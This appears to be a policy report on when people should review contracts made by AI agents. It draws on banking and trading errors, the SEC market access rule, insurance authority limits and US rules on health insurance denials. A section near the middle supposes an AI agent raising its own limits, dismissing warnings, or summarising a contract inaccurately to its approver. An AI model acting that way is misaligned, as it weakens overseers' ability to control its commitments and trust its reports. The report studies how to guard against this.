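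According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the easiest way to process the exchange in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside the bank, or Flexcube would send the principal out by wire. The bank's manual told them to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each, but they ticked only PRINCIPAL.

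Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the transaction. Two of them worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the third was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

| Role | What the person relied on | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The entry screen with the three boxes | Ticked one box and emailed that the principal would go to the wash account |
| Checker | The maker's entry and email | Agreed, and repeated the description in an email to the approver |
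| Approver | The checker's email | Replied "Looks good, please proceed" |

Flexcube then warned the checker that "funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning did not state the amount. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

The third approver added very little because all three people wrongly believed that one box was enough. If each had independently missed one error in ten, only one in 1,000 would have got past all of them. But when reviewers share a mistaken belief, the third is no more likely than the first to catch the resulting error. The Financial Stability Board suggested dual authorisation for AI agents' larger transactions, which would require one fewer approver than this case had.

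Comparing the amounts would have worked better. Citibank had received only the interest from Revlon, and its notices to the lenders mentioned only interest. Software that checked the outgoing payment against either would have found an unexplained $894 million. Showing the figure to a person might not have been enough. After the payment, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both the interest and the principal as paid, and still noticed nothing wrong because he thought the principal had gone to the wash account.

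The checker discovered the error the next morning during a routine reconciliation, and Citibank asked for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders' managers returned about $385 million, but ten others kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, since Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake, but an exception can let a creditor keep money it is owed if it had no notice of the mistake. A trial court applied the exception in 2021 and let the ten managers keep the money. On 8 September 2022 the appeals court overturned that judgment because the managers had notice of the mistake and their clients were not yet entitled to repayment.

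All ten settled that December and agreed to return the money, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* (2022). By then about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back, Insurance Journal (2022) reports. Under the settlement, according to Banking Dive, Citibank would give certain interest and principal payments to lenders who had repaid it. Citibank won, but only after more than two years of litigation, which a smaller firm might not have survived.

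### The London trader and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system let traders enter the size of a basket, a group of shares to trade together, in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, with 349 orders across 13 countries.

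The trader checked the size, but a data feed had failed. The field the trader looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without a price, the system used minus one instead, so the field showed –58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most concerned soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total, but because of the missing market data, its message showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion,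 and the trader clicked "OK".

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says traders could "click through" such pop-ups with ease. Other controls stopped most of the basket:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
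| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a strange position in another system and cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after submitting it. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been much larger if the trading algorithm had not been designed to spread the sales over the whole day.

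The hard blocks applied to each order separately, rejecting any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, more than ten times what the trader had meant to sell in total. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the value of a whole basket in 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident.

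The people monitoring the trades were no more effective than the warnings. One team was covering for absent colleagues and failed to escalate 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

Citigroup had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. An AI agent's limit could weaken in the same way if a firm raised it for one busy week and forgot to lower it.

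In May 2024 the FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both amounts included a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority treated the failures as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the company's trading controls since 2018.

One of the earlier incidents it describes shows how a limit can lead staff to split a transaction. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a client's purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order, so Citigroup staff divided it into two orders. The first reached the day's closing auction with no maximum price, but the second order and a matching sale missed it. The large unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Staff had split the order as a routine way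 to keep within the limit, not to deceive anyone.

After the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave London the same $4 billion limit on baskets and cut its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake. But $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader had intended to sell, so a smaller mistake, such as one extra zero, could still get through.

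### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the firm's loss at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The fault began when a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The old function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing the function again. As a result, when customers'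 orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after it had filled them.

The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, with an average of only about 100 shares per trade. A value threshold for individual trades would have caught very few of them, if any, because the danger came from the number of trades.

Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and its monitoring screen did not display it, so anyone watching had to remember it.

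Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The firm had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, which had been in force for a year. The firm lacked adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and it had no overall limit that could block them automatically. It had also tested and installed its software carelessly. The SEC thought the incident could have been prevented by a simple check by a second technician, which would have meant approving the software in advance rather than its trades.

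Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and had already given other brokers a strong reason to check their systems.

### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the market without any checks.

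The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to set financial limits in advance on each customer's total orders and on their own, and to reject orders that would exceed those limits. Brokers must also have controls designed to reject orders that appear to have a mistaken price or size or to duplicate earlier ones. These checks can apply to a single order or to several orders over a short period.

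A broker must apply the limits automatically before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) shows why with the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

For the same reason, brokers must count orders when they send them rather than when they are filled. Some firms objected that this would exaggerate their risk, because certain strategies involve placing many orders but completing only a few. The SEC let brokers discount unfilled orders if they had a reasonable model of how many would go through and kept checking its accuracy.

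Adding up orders is harder when a customer trades on several exchanges. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a total limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it cannot raise one limit just because the customer has not used another. This wastes some of the customer's total limit, but it keeps the customer's orders within $1 million even if the five systems do not share information.

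The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a hedge fund that trades through it cannot raise its own limit. The broker may use another company's software, but must be able to monitor and adjust the controls itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC considered inadequate because the chief executive had not certified that the controls met the rule.

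The SEC lets brokers set the amounts. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), its staff say that choosing a dollar figure requires the broker's "reasonable business judgment". The broker must be ready to show why it chose the figure and how the figure limits losses. This is close to the British approach, in which firms set their own limits and are responsible for them, except that the SEC prescribes how the limits must work.

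That freedom has caused some problems. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, still finds firms with unreasonable limits and firms that cannot justify theirs. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA also criticises brokers that fail to return a limit to its original level after a temporary increase, much as Citigroup failed to do in London.

Under the market access rule, people set the limits and software enforces them, but the rule does not require anyone to review a large order. It is therefore a model for controlling AI agents but not for human review of their contracts. The SEC staff apply the rule equally to orders that a trader types and orders that a computer generates. A regulator could treat human and automated contracts alike too, which would avoid the separate treatment that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law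 warned against.

### Hard blocks, warnings and prior approval

The main difference between a hard block, a warning and prior approval is who can let a transaction continue.

| Control | What happens above the limit | Who can let the transaction continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | The software rejects it | Nobody, unless someone with authority changes the limit | Mistakes below the limit pass |
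| Warning | The software asks for confirmation | The person who entered it | That person may not read the warning |
| Prior approval | It waits for a decision | Someone other than the person who entered it | The approver may share the first person's mistake |

A hard block is the most reliable of the three against very large errors because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. However, the firm must set it above the largest legitimate transaction it might make, which leaves a wide gap between normal transactions and the limit. A lower limit would narrow the gap but reject some legitimate transactions. Brokers raised a similar concern with the SEC about controls on duplicate orders, because a customer may want to place the same order twice.

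Prior approval can cover the gap between a firm's usual trades and the largest it should allow. Suppose a trading desk normally sells up to $100 million of shares at a time and occasionally sells $3 billion. It could require a second person's approval above $100 million and block anything above $4 billion. If a trader typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would go to a colleague, who could check whether the client wanted to sell that much. A $444 billion order would be blocked without going to the colleague.

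Warnings are easy to add and hardly slow anyone down, so they suit small mistakes that the user can recognise at once. They work badly when most of them are false alarms. The London trader carried on despite 711 messages, but would probably have stopped if a single message had read "You are about to sell $444 billion of shares".

Firms can also make warnings harder to dismiss. FINRA recommends that staff follow written steps when an order triggers a soft block and record their reasons for releasing it. A supervisor should review those reasons separately. Reviewing them before the release makes the review a form of prior approval, while a later review can improve the next decision but cannot stop a bad trade.

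Human approval may still be useful even though it failed to stop the mistaken Revlon payment. When an approver catches a mistaken payment, there is usually no lawsuit or fine, and so no public account of it. Measuring how often approval succeeds would require a record of both the errors that approvers stopped and those they missed.

### From fixed software to AI agents

The software in all three cases followed fixed rules. Flexcube and Citigroup's order system carried out what people had typed, and Knight's server ran old code as written. An AI agent could fail in other ways, such as misreading a request in ordinary language or agreeing to terms its user never considered. The three cases don't show how often that would happen, but some of their lessons about controls apply whatever caused the error.

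A firm should keep an agent's limits outside the agent's control, just as the market access rule keeps a broker's limits outside its customers' control. If an agent can raise its own limit or dismiss its own warnings, the limit depends on the same judgement that may have failed. An agent would read all 711 warnings, unlike the London trader. But if it had misunderstood the task, it might decide that the warnings were normal, just as Citibank's checker expected money to leave the bank.

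The person who approves an agent's contract also needs information that does not come from the agent. Suppose a hospital's agent reports that it has renewed a cleaning contract for £40,000, but the contract commits the hospital to £40,000 a year for five years. A manager who reads only the agent's summary will approve it, much as Citibank's manager relied on an email that described the payment incorrectly. Separate software could extract the payments and contract length from the final document and show the manager the total of £200,000.

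A transaction should stop when information is missing. In London, a failed data feed produced a misleading figure, and the most useful warning showed no number because market data was missing. If the hospital's software cannot calculate a contract's value, it should send the contract to a person instead of treating the value as zero or using the agent's estimate.

A cap on an agent's total commitments would limit the damage from a repeated mistake like Knight Capital's. The firm must also decide in advance who can disconnect the agent and when. Disconnecting the agent would prevent new contracts, but the firm would still have to deal with the ones it had already made.

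Prior approval is more practical for many contracts than for share trades. A trader who waits ten minutes for approval may lose a good price, while a hospital can usually wait a few hours to renew its cleaning contract. However, automatic limits are harder to apply to contracts. Software can calculate a trade's value by multiplying the number of shares by their price, but the cost of a contract may depend on a clause that matters only if something goes wrong, such as an unlimited indemnity.

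## Underwriting authority limits in insurance

Insurers set authority limits for their employees and agents, usually combining a value threshold with a complexity threshold. The limits also deal with contracts whose cost is unknown in advance, since a policy may lead to no claim or a very large one. Each insurer sets its own limits, so they are a model for how a review threshold could work but not an example of a regulator imposing one.

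### Who can commit an insurer

A customer applies for cover and describes the risk, such as the age of a building and its contents. An underwriter, the person who assesses risks for an insurer, decides whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions. The contract usually takes effect when one side accepts the other's offer, which insurers call binding the risk. This can happen before the insurer issues the policy document.

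Only someone with the insurer's authority, such as a staff underwriter or an outside agent, can bind it. A broker usually acts for the customer and needs separate permission to commit the insurer. If an agent exceeds a limit that the customer had no reason to know about, courts will often hold the insurer to the policy and leave it to recover its loss from the agent. The same approach would suit an AI system that skipped a required review, because the customer would keep the cover and the insurer would pay for its own mistake.

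Many of the clearest authority limits come from Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates insure risks. A company called a managing agent runs each syndicate. i-law's *Lloyd's Brokers and Other Agents of the Assured* explains that business generally reaches a syndicate through a broker, who takes it to the managing agent, or through a coverholder. The *Coverholder Welcome Pack* (Lloyd's, 2021) describes a coverholder as an outside company, approved by Lloyd's, to which a managing agent delegates underwriting or claims handling.

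### What a coverholder may accept

The contract between the managing agent and the coverholder is a binding authority agreement, or binder. According to i-law, a binder typically lets the coverholder accept certain classes of risk up to set limits, usually without asking the insurers first. The maximum normally applies to each risk and can differ between classes, so a coverholder might insure shops for up to £2 million and restaurants for up to £1 million. A binder can also limit the length of the policies and the places they cover.

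For most property insurance, insurers base underwriting authority limits on the sum insured, which is what they could lose, rather than on the much smaller premium. Any value threshold for AI-generated contracts would raise the same choice between measuring the potential loss and measuring the price the customer pays.

Other people check the limits. Under Lloyd's *Referral criteria*, managing agents need Lloyd's approval for some high-risk features before they can grant or change a coverholder's permissions. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents managing agents, publishes a coverholder audit template in which the auditor is to summarise the binder's limits, territories, classes of business and expected premium income (LMA, 2025). In New Jersey, a coverholder licensed as a surplus lines agent (one who places business with insurers from outside the state's licensed market) must file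 the binder with the insurance commissioner before using it. A regulator could require firms to file an AI agent's limits in the same way without setting the figures itself.

A limit on each risk does not cap an insurer's total exposure. Suppose a coverholder may insure houses for up to £500,000 each and accepts 200 houses on the same flood plain at £400,000 each. Every policy is within the limit, but one flood could cost the syndicate up to £80 million. Insurers therefore also add up their exposure by location. Aggregation rules for AI-generated contracts are usually meant to catch one purchase split into several orders, but they may also need to catch contracts with unrelated customers who could all suffer losses from the same event.

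### One policy, with a person and with an algorithm

In a hypothetical example, a furniture wholesaler wants to insure a warehouse worth £4.2 million and stock worth £1.6 million. The coverholder may accept commercial property up to £5 million per site and must refer anything larger, as well as any building that has flooded before. An underwriter at the syndicate may accept up to £20 million.

| Step | With a person | With an algorithm |
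|---|---|---|
| Value the risk | An employee reads the application and adds up £5.8 million | Software extracts the two figures and adds them up |
| Check the limits | The employee sees that the total is too high and refers it | The software makes the same comparison and withholds its quote |
| Decide the referral | The syndicate's underwriter asks about sprinklers and sets the terms | The same underwriter does this, perhaps with a summary from the software |
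| Bind the risk | The employee issues the policy once the customer accepts | The software issues the policy on the underwriter's terms |

The software saves little time on this policy, which still has to wait for the underwriter. It saves much more when the total is below the limit. If the stock were worth only £600,000, the total would be £4.8 million and the software could bind the risk in seconds.

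The software could get the total wrong. Suppose the wholesaler lists its stock in a separate spreadsheet and the software reads only the main form. It values the risk at £4.2 million, finds it within the limit and binds it. A person could also miss the spreadsheet, but might notice that a furniture wholesaler had declared no stock. The insurer could add a rule that refers any warehouse with no declared stock, but it would have to anticipate the problem first.

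### How Ki follows other underwriters

Ki is an insurance business at Lloyd's that uses an algorithm to accept shares of large risks. Brit, an established Lloyd's insurer, developed the algorithm with Google and University College London, according to Lloyd's (*Ki collaboration between Brit and Google Cloud*). Ki has since opened its platform to other insurers. Insurance Journal reports that Ki managed $1.11 billion of premium in 2025, and that the addition of Tokio Marine Kiln in April 2026 would let brokers use the platform to reach six syndicates.

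Several syndicates usually share a large risk at Lloyd's. One of them, the leader, negotiates the price and terms with the broker. The others, called followers, each take a percentage, known as a line, and the broker records the shares on a document called the slip. Ki is always a follower. It accepts the leader's price and terms and takes no part in agreeing claims.

Ki's main decision is how large a line to take. Ki says it uses a machine learning model built from about 250,000 policies and 25 years of data, with rules that keep line sizes consistent and people overseeing the process. The algorithm also considers factors other than price, such as the risk's location.

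The most important limit on Ki depends on who else has accepted the risk. Ki's *Built for brokers* guarantees a line within seconds as long as a "Nominated Syndicate" is on the slip. An older description from Brit says Ki can also follow policies that Brit has underwritten, and lists 31 classes of business. The algorithm can commit a syndicate without any of the syndicate's employees reading the contract, but normally only after an underwriter at another firm has studied the risk.

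This suggests that review thresholds for AI-generated contracts could also depend on who negotiated the terms. A regulator could let an AI system accept terms that a qualified person had negotiated elsewhere, and require human review of all others. That person would need a stake in the result, as a lead underwriter has when its own syndicate takes a share of the risk. A hospital's AI purchasing agent, for example, could accept terms that a larger hospital group had just negotiated with the same supplier.

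The leader's review leaves gaps for a follower. If a leader charges £200,000 to insure a factory when a fair price would be £250,000, Ki receives £20,000 for a 10% share instead of £25,000. A human follower might notice the low price and decline, but Ki accepts the leader's price and can protect itself mainly by taking a smaller line. The leader also has no reason to check whether Ki already insures ten other buildings on the same street. If several syndicates rely on the same algorithm, a mistake in it could affect all of them at once.

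### An insurer whose underwriters check every draft

The FSB describes a large international insurer that uses AI before the customer has formally applied. Sales staff email client details to the underwriting team and ask for a preliminary assessment, which helps the people selling the policy decide which insurers to approach. The team receives about 4,000 of these requests a month. A simple case used to take one working day, and a complex one took two or three. An AI system now analyses the email and drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft.

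The 45 seconds probably cover only the drafting. If an underwriter spent ten minutes on each review, 4,000 drafts would take about 670 hours a month, roughly the work of four or five full-time employees. A large insurer can afford that, but the workload creates pressure to review faster. The FSB does not report how long the reviews take or how many drafts the underwriters correct.

An error in these drafts can do harm even though they are not contracts and do not commit the insurer to anything. If the system misreads "controlled diabetes" as "uncontrolled diabetes", the salesperson may steer the client away from an insurer that would have offered a good price, and the client may never learn why. An authority limit would not catch this error, because it applies when someone accepts a risk, and nobody has been asked to accept one at this stage.

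The insurer could use a threshold to divide drafts among its reviewers. A junior underwriter could check simple drafts for small policies and a senior underwriter could check the rest, so a person would still review every draft.

### What insurance supervisors ask for

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin has no force until a state adopts it (InsuranceNewsNet, *AI is here, but who will regulate it?*). By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026).

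The bulletin expects each insurer to have a written programme for using AI responsibly and encourages testing for errors and bias. An insurer should match its controls to the risk for consumers, taking into account how far people are involved in the final decision. It can therefore decide for itself which policies a person must approve. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, reported that state regulators disagreed about whether to go further and write a model law. In the meantime, 12 states have tried out a tool for examining insurers' AI systems, in a trial from March to September 2026 (Fenwick, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, 2026).

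New York's own guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing and deals mainly with unfair discrimination. Insurers should test whether their AI systems treat protected groups worse without good reason, and they remain responsible for tools they buy from other companies.

In an August 2025 opinion addressed to national supervisors, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) explained how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, such as those that price motor insurance. EIOPA wants human oversight in proportion to the risk, along with good data, records and explanations. It leaves insurers to work out what that means for a particular contract.

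Texas comes much closer to requiring prior approval. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (12 June 2026) says that if a company uses AI to make a "consequential decision", the department expects a person to "review and agree with all decisions before action is taken". The bulletin sets no minimum sum and does not define "consequential".

The cost of human review depends on which decisions count as consequential, which the department has not defined. Suppose an insurer sells 500,000 motor policies a year online. If every sale is consequential and each review takes two minutes, the insurer needs about ten full-time reviewers, and customers can no longer buy cover instantly at midnight. If only refusals and cancellations count, it needs far fewer reviewers. The department says it does not aim to prescribe specific practices, so an insurer might persuade it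 that checking a sample of routine sales is enough. A value threshold would be clearer, but it could exempt a refusal that leaves someone unable to drive to work.

The Texas Department of Insurance also reminds companies that state law reserves certain work for licence holders. Only a licensed agent may receive an application or inspect a risk, and only a licensed adjuster may investigate a loss. These laws long predate modern AI but may limit what an AI system can do alone. An agency that holds a licence as a company could argue that its software works under that licence. If that argument held, the rule would not guarantee that any individual looked at the policy.

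### Bills on refused property and motor claims

Several recent bills would have required a person to take part in decisions against policyholders. They covered claims and underwriting for homes, cars and other property, as well as health insurance, which has its own rules on review by doctors. In NAIC surveys cited by the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), 88% of 193 motor insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used AI or planned to.

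| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 527 (2026) | A qualified person decides every refusal or reduction of a claim | Passed the House 108–0, died in the Senate on 13 March 2026 |
| Hawaii SB 2953 (2026) | Insurers may not take certain adverse underwriting decisions on homes solely from aerial images and AI | Failed |
| National Council of Insurance Legislators' model act (2025) | A person decides whether to refuse a claim | Draft of June 2025, with no force unless a state enacts it |

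The most detailed bill is the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). It would let an insurer use AI to recommend refusing a claim, but someone with authority to handle the claim would have to make the decision. That person would first have to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI system, then check its output and decide that the claim was not payable. This would require more than approving a recommendation, and is meant to stop the reviewer from simply adopting the system's view.

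Insurers would also have had to record who made each decision, when, and on what basis. An examiner could use those records to test whether the reviews were real, for example by counting how many claims one employee refused in an hour.

Insurance Journal reports that Hillary Cassel, the bill's sponsor and a lawyer for policyholders, said she introduced it partly because of the 2024 shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Florida senators had considered a similar measure, *CS for SB 794* (2025), a year earlier. The House passed the 2026 bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

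Hawaii's Senate bill dealt with an earlier stage, when an insurer decides whether to cover a home. An AI system might mistake solar panels for roof damage in an aerial photograph and recommend against renewing the policy. The bill would have let homeowners see the images, dispute them or repair the problem. Civil Beat's *SB 2953* (2026) lists it as failed. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, covers insurers' use of AI more generally in its draft *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft was due for discussion in July 2025, and Hilton reports that it would leave claim refusals to a person.

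Florida's rule would have triggered human review by type of decision, covering refusals of any size. But it would also have let software approve claims of any size, so the insurer would still have needed an authority limit to protect itself from paying a false $2 million claim. An insurer could protect both itself and its claimants by sending every refusal and every large payment to a person.

### Why large buyers get less protection

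Insurance law often protects large commercial customers less than households. The Florida bill would have required a human decision to refuse a claim on a family car but not on a container ship, because it would have exempted "wet marine" insurance, which covers ships and their cargo. It would also have exempted reinsurance, which insurers buy from each other. Both kinds of contract can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

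EU law treats insurance for ships, aircraft and goods in transit as "large risks" whoever buys it. Ordinary commercial property and liability insurance also counts if the buyer exceeds two of three limits, which the original 2009 directive set at a balance sheet of €6.2 million, a turnover of €12.8 million and 250 employees. Sellers do not have to give buyers of large-risk insurance much of the information that other customers receive, such as how the seller is paid.

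American federal law has a similar category for buying cover from insurers not licensed in the buyer's state. A broker normally has to search the licensed market first. The broker can skip this search for a large company that employs a qualified risk manager, spends more than $100,000 a year on commercial insurance and meets one of several size tests. The broker must warn the company that licensed insurers may offer more protection, and the company must ask in writing for an unlicensed insurer.

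These exemptions are based on the assumption that a large buyer can protect its own interests. A chemicals group with £80 million of cover has a broker and lawyers, while a retired couple insuring their home may not know that the policy excludes floods.

A value threshold would do the reverse, as with the bank's loans to the nurse and the furniture manufacturer. With a £1 million threshold, a person would check the chemicals group's policy but not the couple's. That makes sense if the rule is meant to keep the insurer solvent, but not if it is meant to protect customers.

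A threshold's purpose also affects how the regulator should measure value. An insurer that accepts £80 million of risk and passes £75 million to reinsurers has £5 million of its own money at stake, provided the reinsurers pay. A threshold meant to protect solvency could use the £5 million figure, but one meant to protect customers would have to consider how the loss would affect them.

A regulator could also let large buyers waive human review in writing, as American law lets them waive the search of the licensed market. This would suit a company that wanted cover within seconds and had its own experts to read the policy. But the buyer could fairly waive only the protection meant for itself. The insurer's other customers also depend on its ability to pay claims, and they would not have agreed to let an AI system accept an £80 million risk alone.

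## Physician review of health insurance denials

When a health insurer refuses to pay for a scan, it is applying its existing contract with the patient, not making a new one. Rules about such refusals are therefore only an analogy for a rule on AI-generated contracts. They are still healthcare's main model of mandatory human review, because several American laws require a clinician to decide before the insurer issues a refusal, even when software has already analysed the request.

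Californian insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Many denials depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Prior authorization is the American term for an insurer deciding this before treatment.

### How California's SB 1120 works

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, or SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. *Senate Bill No. 1120* (California Legislature, 2024) covers health plans, health insurers and the companies they hire to review requests. Its sponsor, Senator Becker, said that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care, according to the California State Senate.

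Suppose a doctor asks a plan to approve a scan for a patient with back pain. The request would go through these steps:

1. Software may compare the request with the plan's criteria. It must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on data about a group.
2. If the request meets the criteria, the plan can approve it.
3. If the request appears to fail, the software must leave the decision to a person, because it may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity.
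4. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, considers the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history, then decides.
5. The plan tells the doctor within 24 hours of the decision and writes to the patient within two business days if it has refused.

The plan normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. A written refusal to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor may call for an explanation, so the reviewer has a good reason to read the file before refusing. A regulator could similarly require each AI-generated contract to include its reviewer's name.

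SB 1120 is less clear about approvals than about denials. Only a qualified clinician may refuse or reduce care, while a plan's other staff may approve it. But the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval arguably involves one. A plan that lets software approve routine requests is assuming that this rule covers only denials and reductions. That reading fits the law's purpose, since the patient gets the treatment.

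The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law against health plans. It checks their compliance during periodic on-site surveys and can fine them for each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The insurance commissioner enforces the law against health insurers. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) tells insurers to open their software to inspection, disclose how they use and oversee it, and periodically review its results. Neither the law nor the guidance sets a minimum time for a clinician's review.

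### Similar rules in other states

Several states passed comparable laws in 2025, but they differ in how far a reviewer may rely on software. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity. An insurer might comply even if a clinician only glanced at the software's recommendation before signing it. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, addresses this by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

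Texas's SB 815 goes further than California's law and bars an automated system from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". An insurer there would take a legal risk if its software recommended denials and its doctors usually agreed. Maryland's HB 820 is closer to California's law and says AI may not replace the role of a healthcare provider.

Some rules also specify who the reviewer should be. The State of Oklahoma's *External medical review and clinical expertise* bars automated review software from appeals. It also treats reviewers as biased if they took part in the earlier decision or work under someone who did. A separate Medicare rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reviewer qualifications and participation*, normally requires a doctor to make the initial decision to refuse another doctor's services, and a dentist to make the decision for another dentist's. By the same logic,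 a lawyer might review an unusual indemnity in a hospital's contract, and a pharmacist might review the drug specifications.

### Algorithms in Medicare Advantage

State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supervises them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires a physician or other suitable professional to review any full or partial denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria.

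CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) says that insurers may not stop paying for nursing facility care or refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone. For example, if software predicts that a woman will need 14 days in a nursing facility after a hip operation, the insurer can use the prediction for planning. Before it stops paying on day 15, it must reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

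Where insurers may add their own coverage criteria, they must publish them, and CMS forbids them to use AI to change the criteria over time. Otherwise, a system that learns from past cases could gradually become stricter without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital could similarly fix the approved contract terms for an AI purchasing agent and let only a person change them.

### WISeR and the pay of its reviewers

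In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, doctors rarely needed permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington that requires permission for 41 types of service, such as steroid injections for back pain, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, which invited technology companies to take part, cites an estimate that about 25% of healthcare spending is wasteful.

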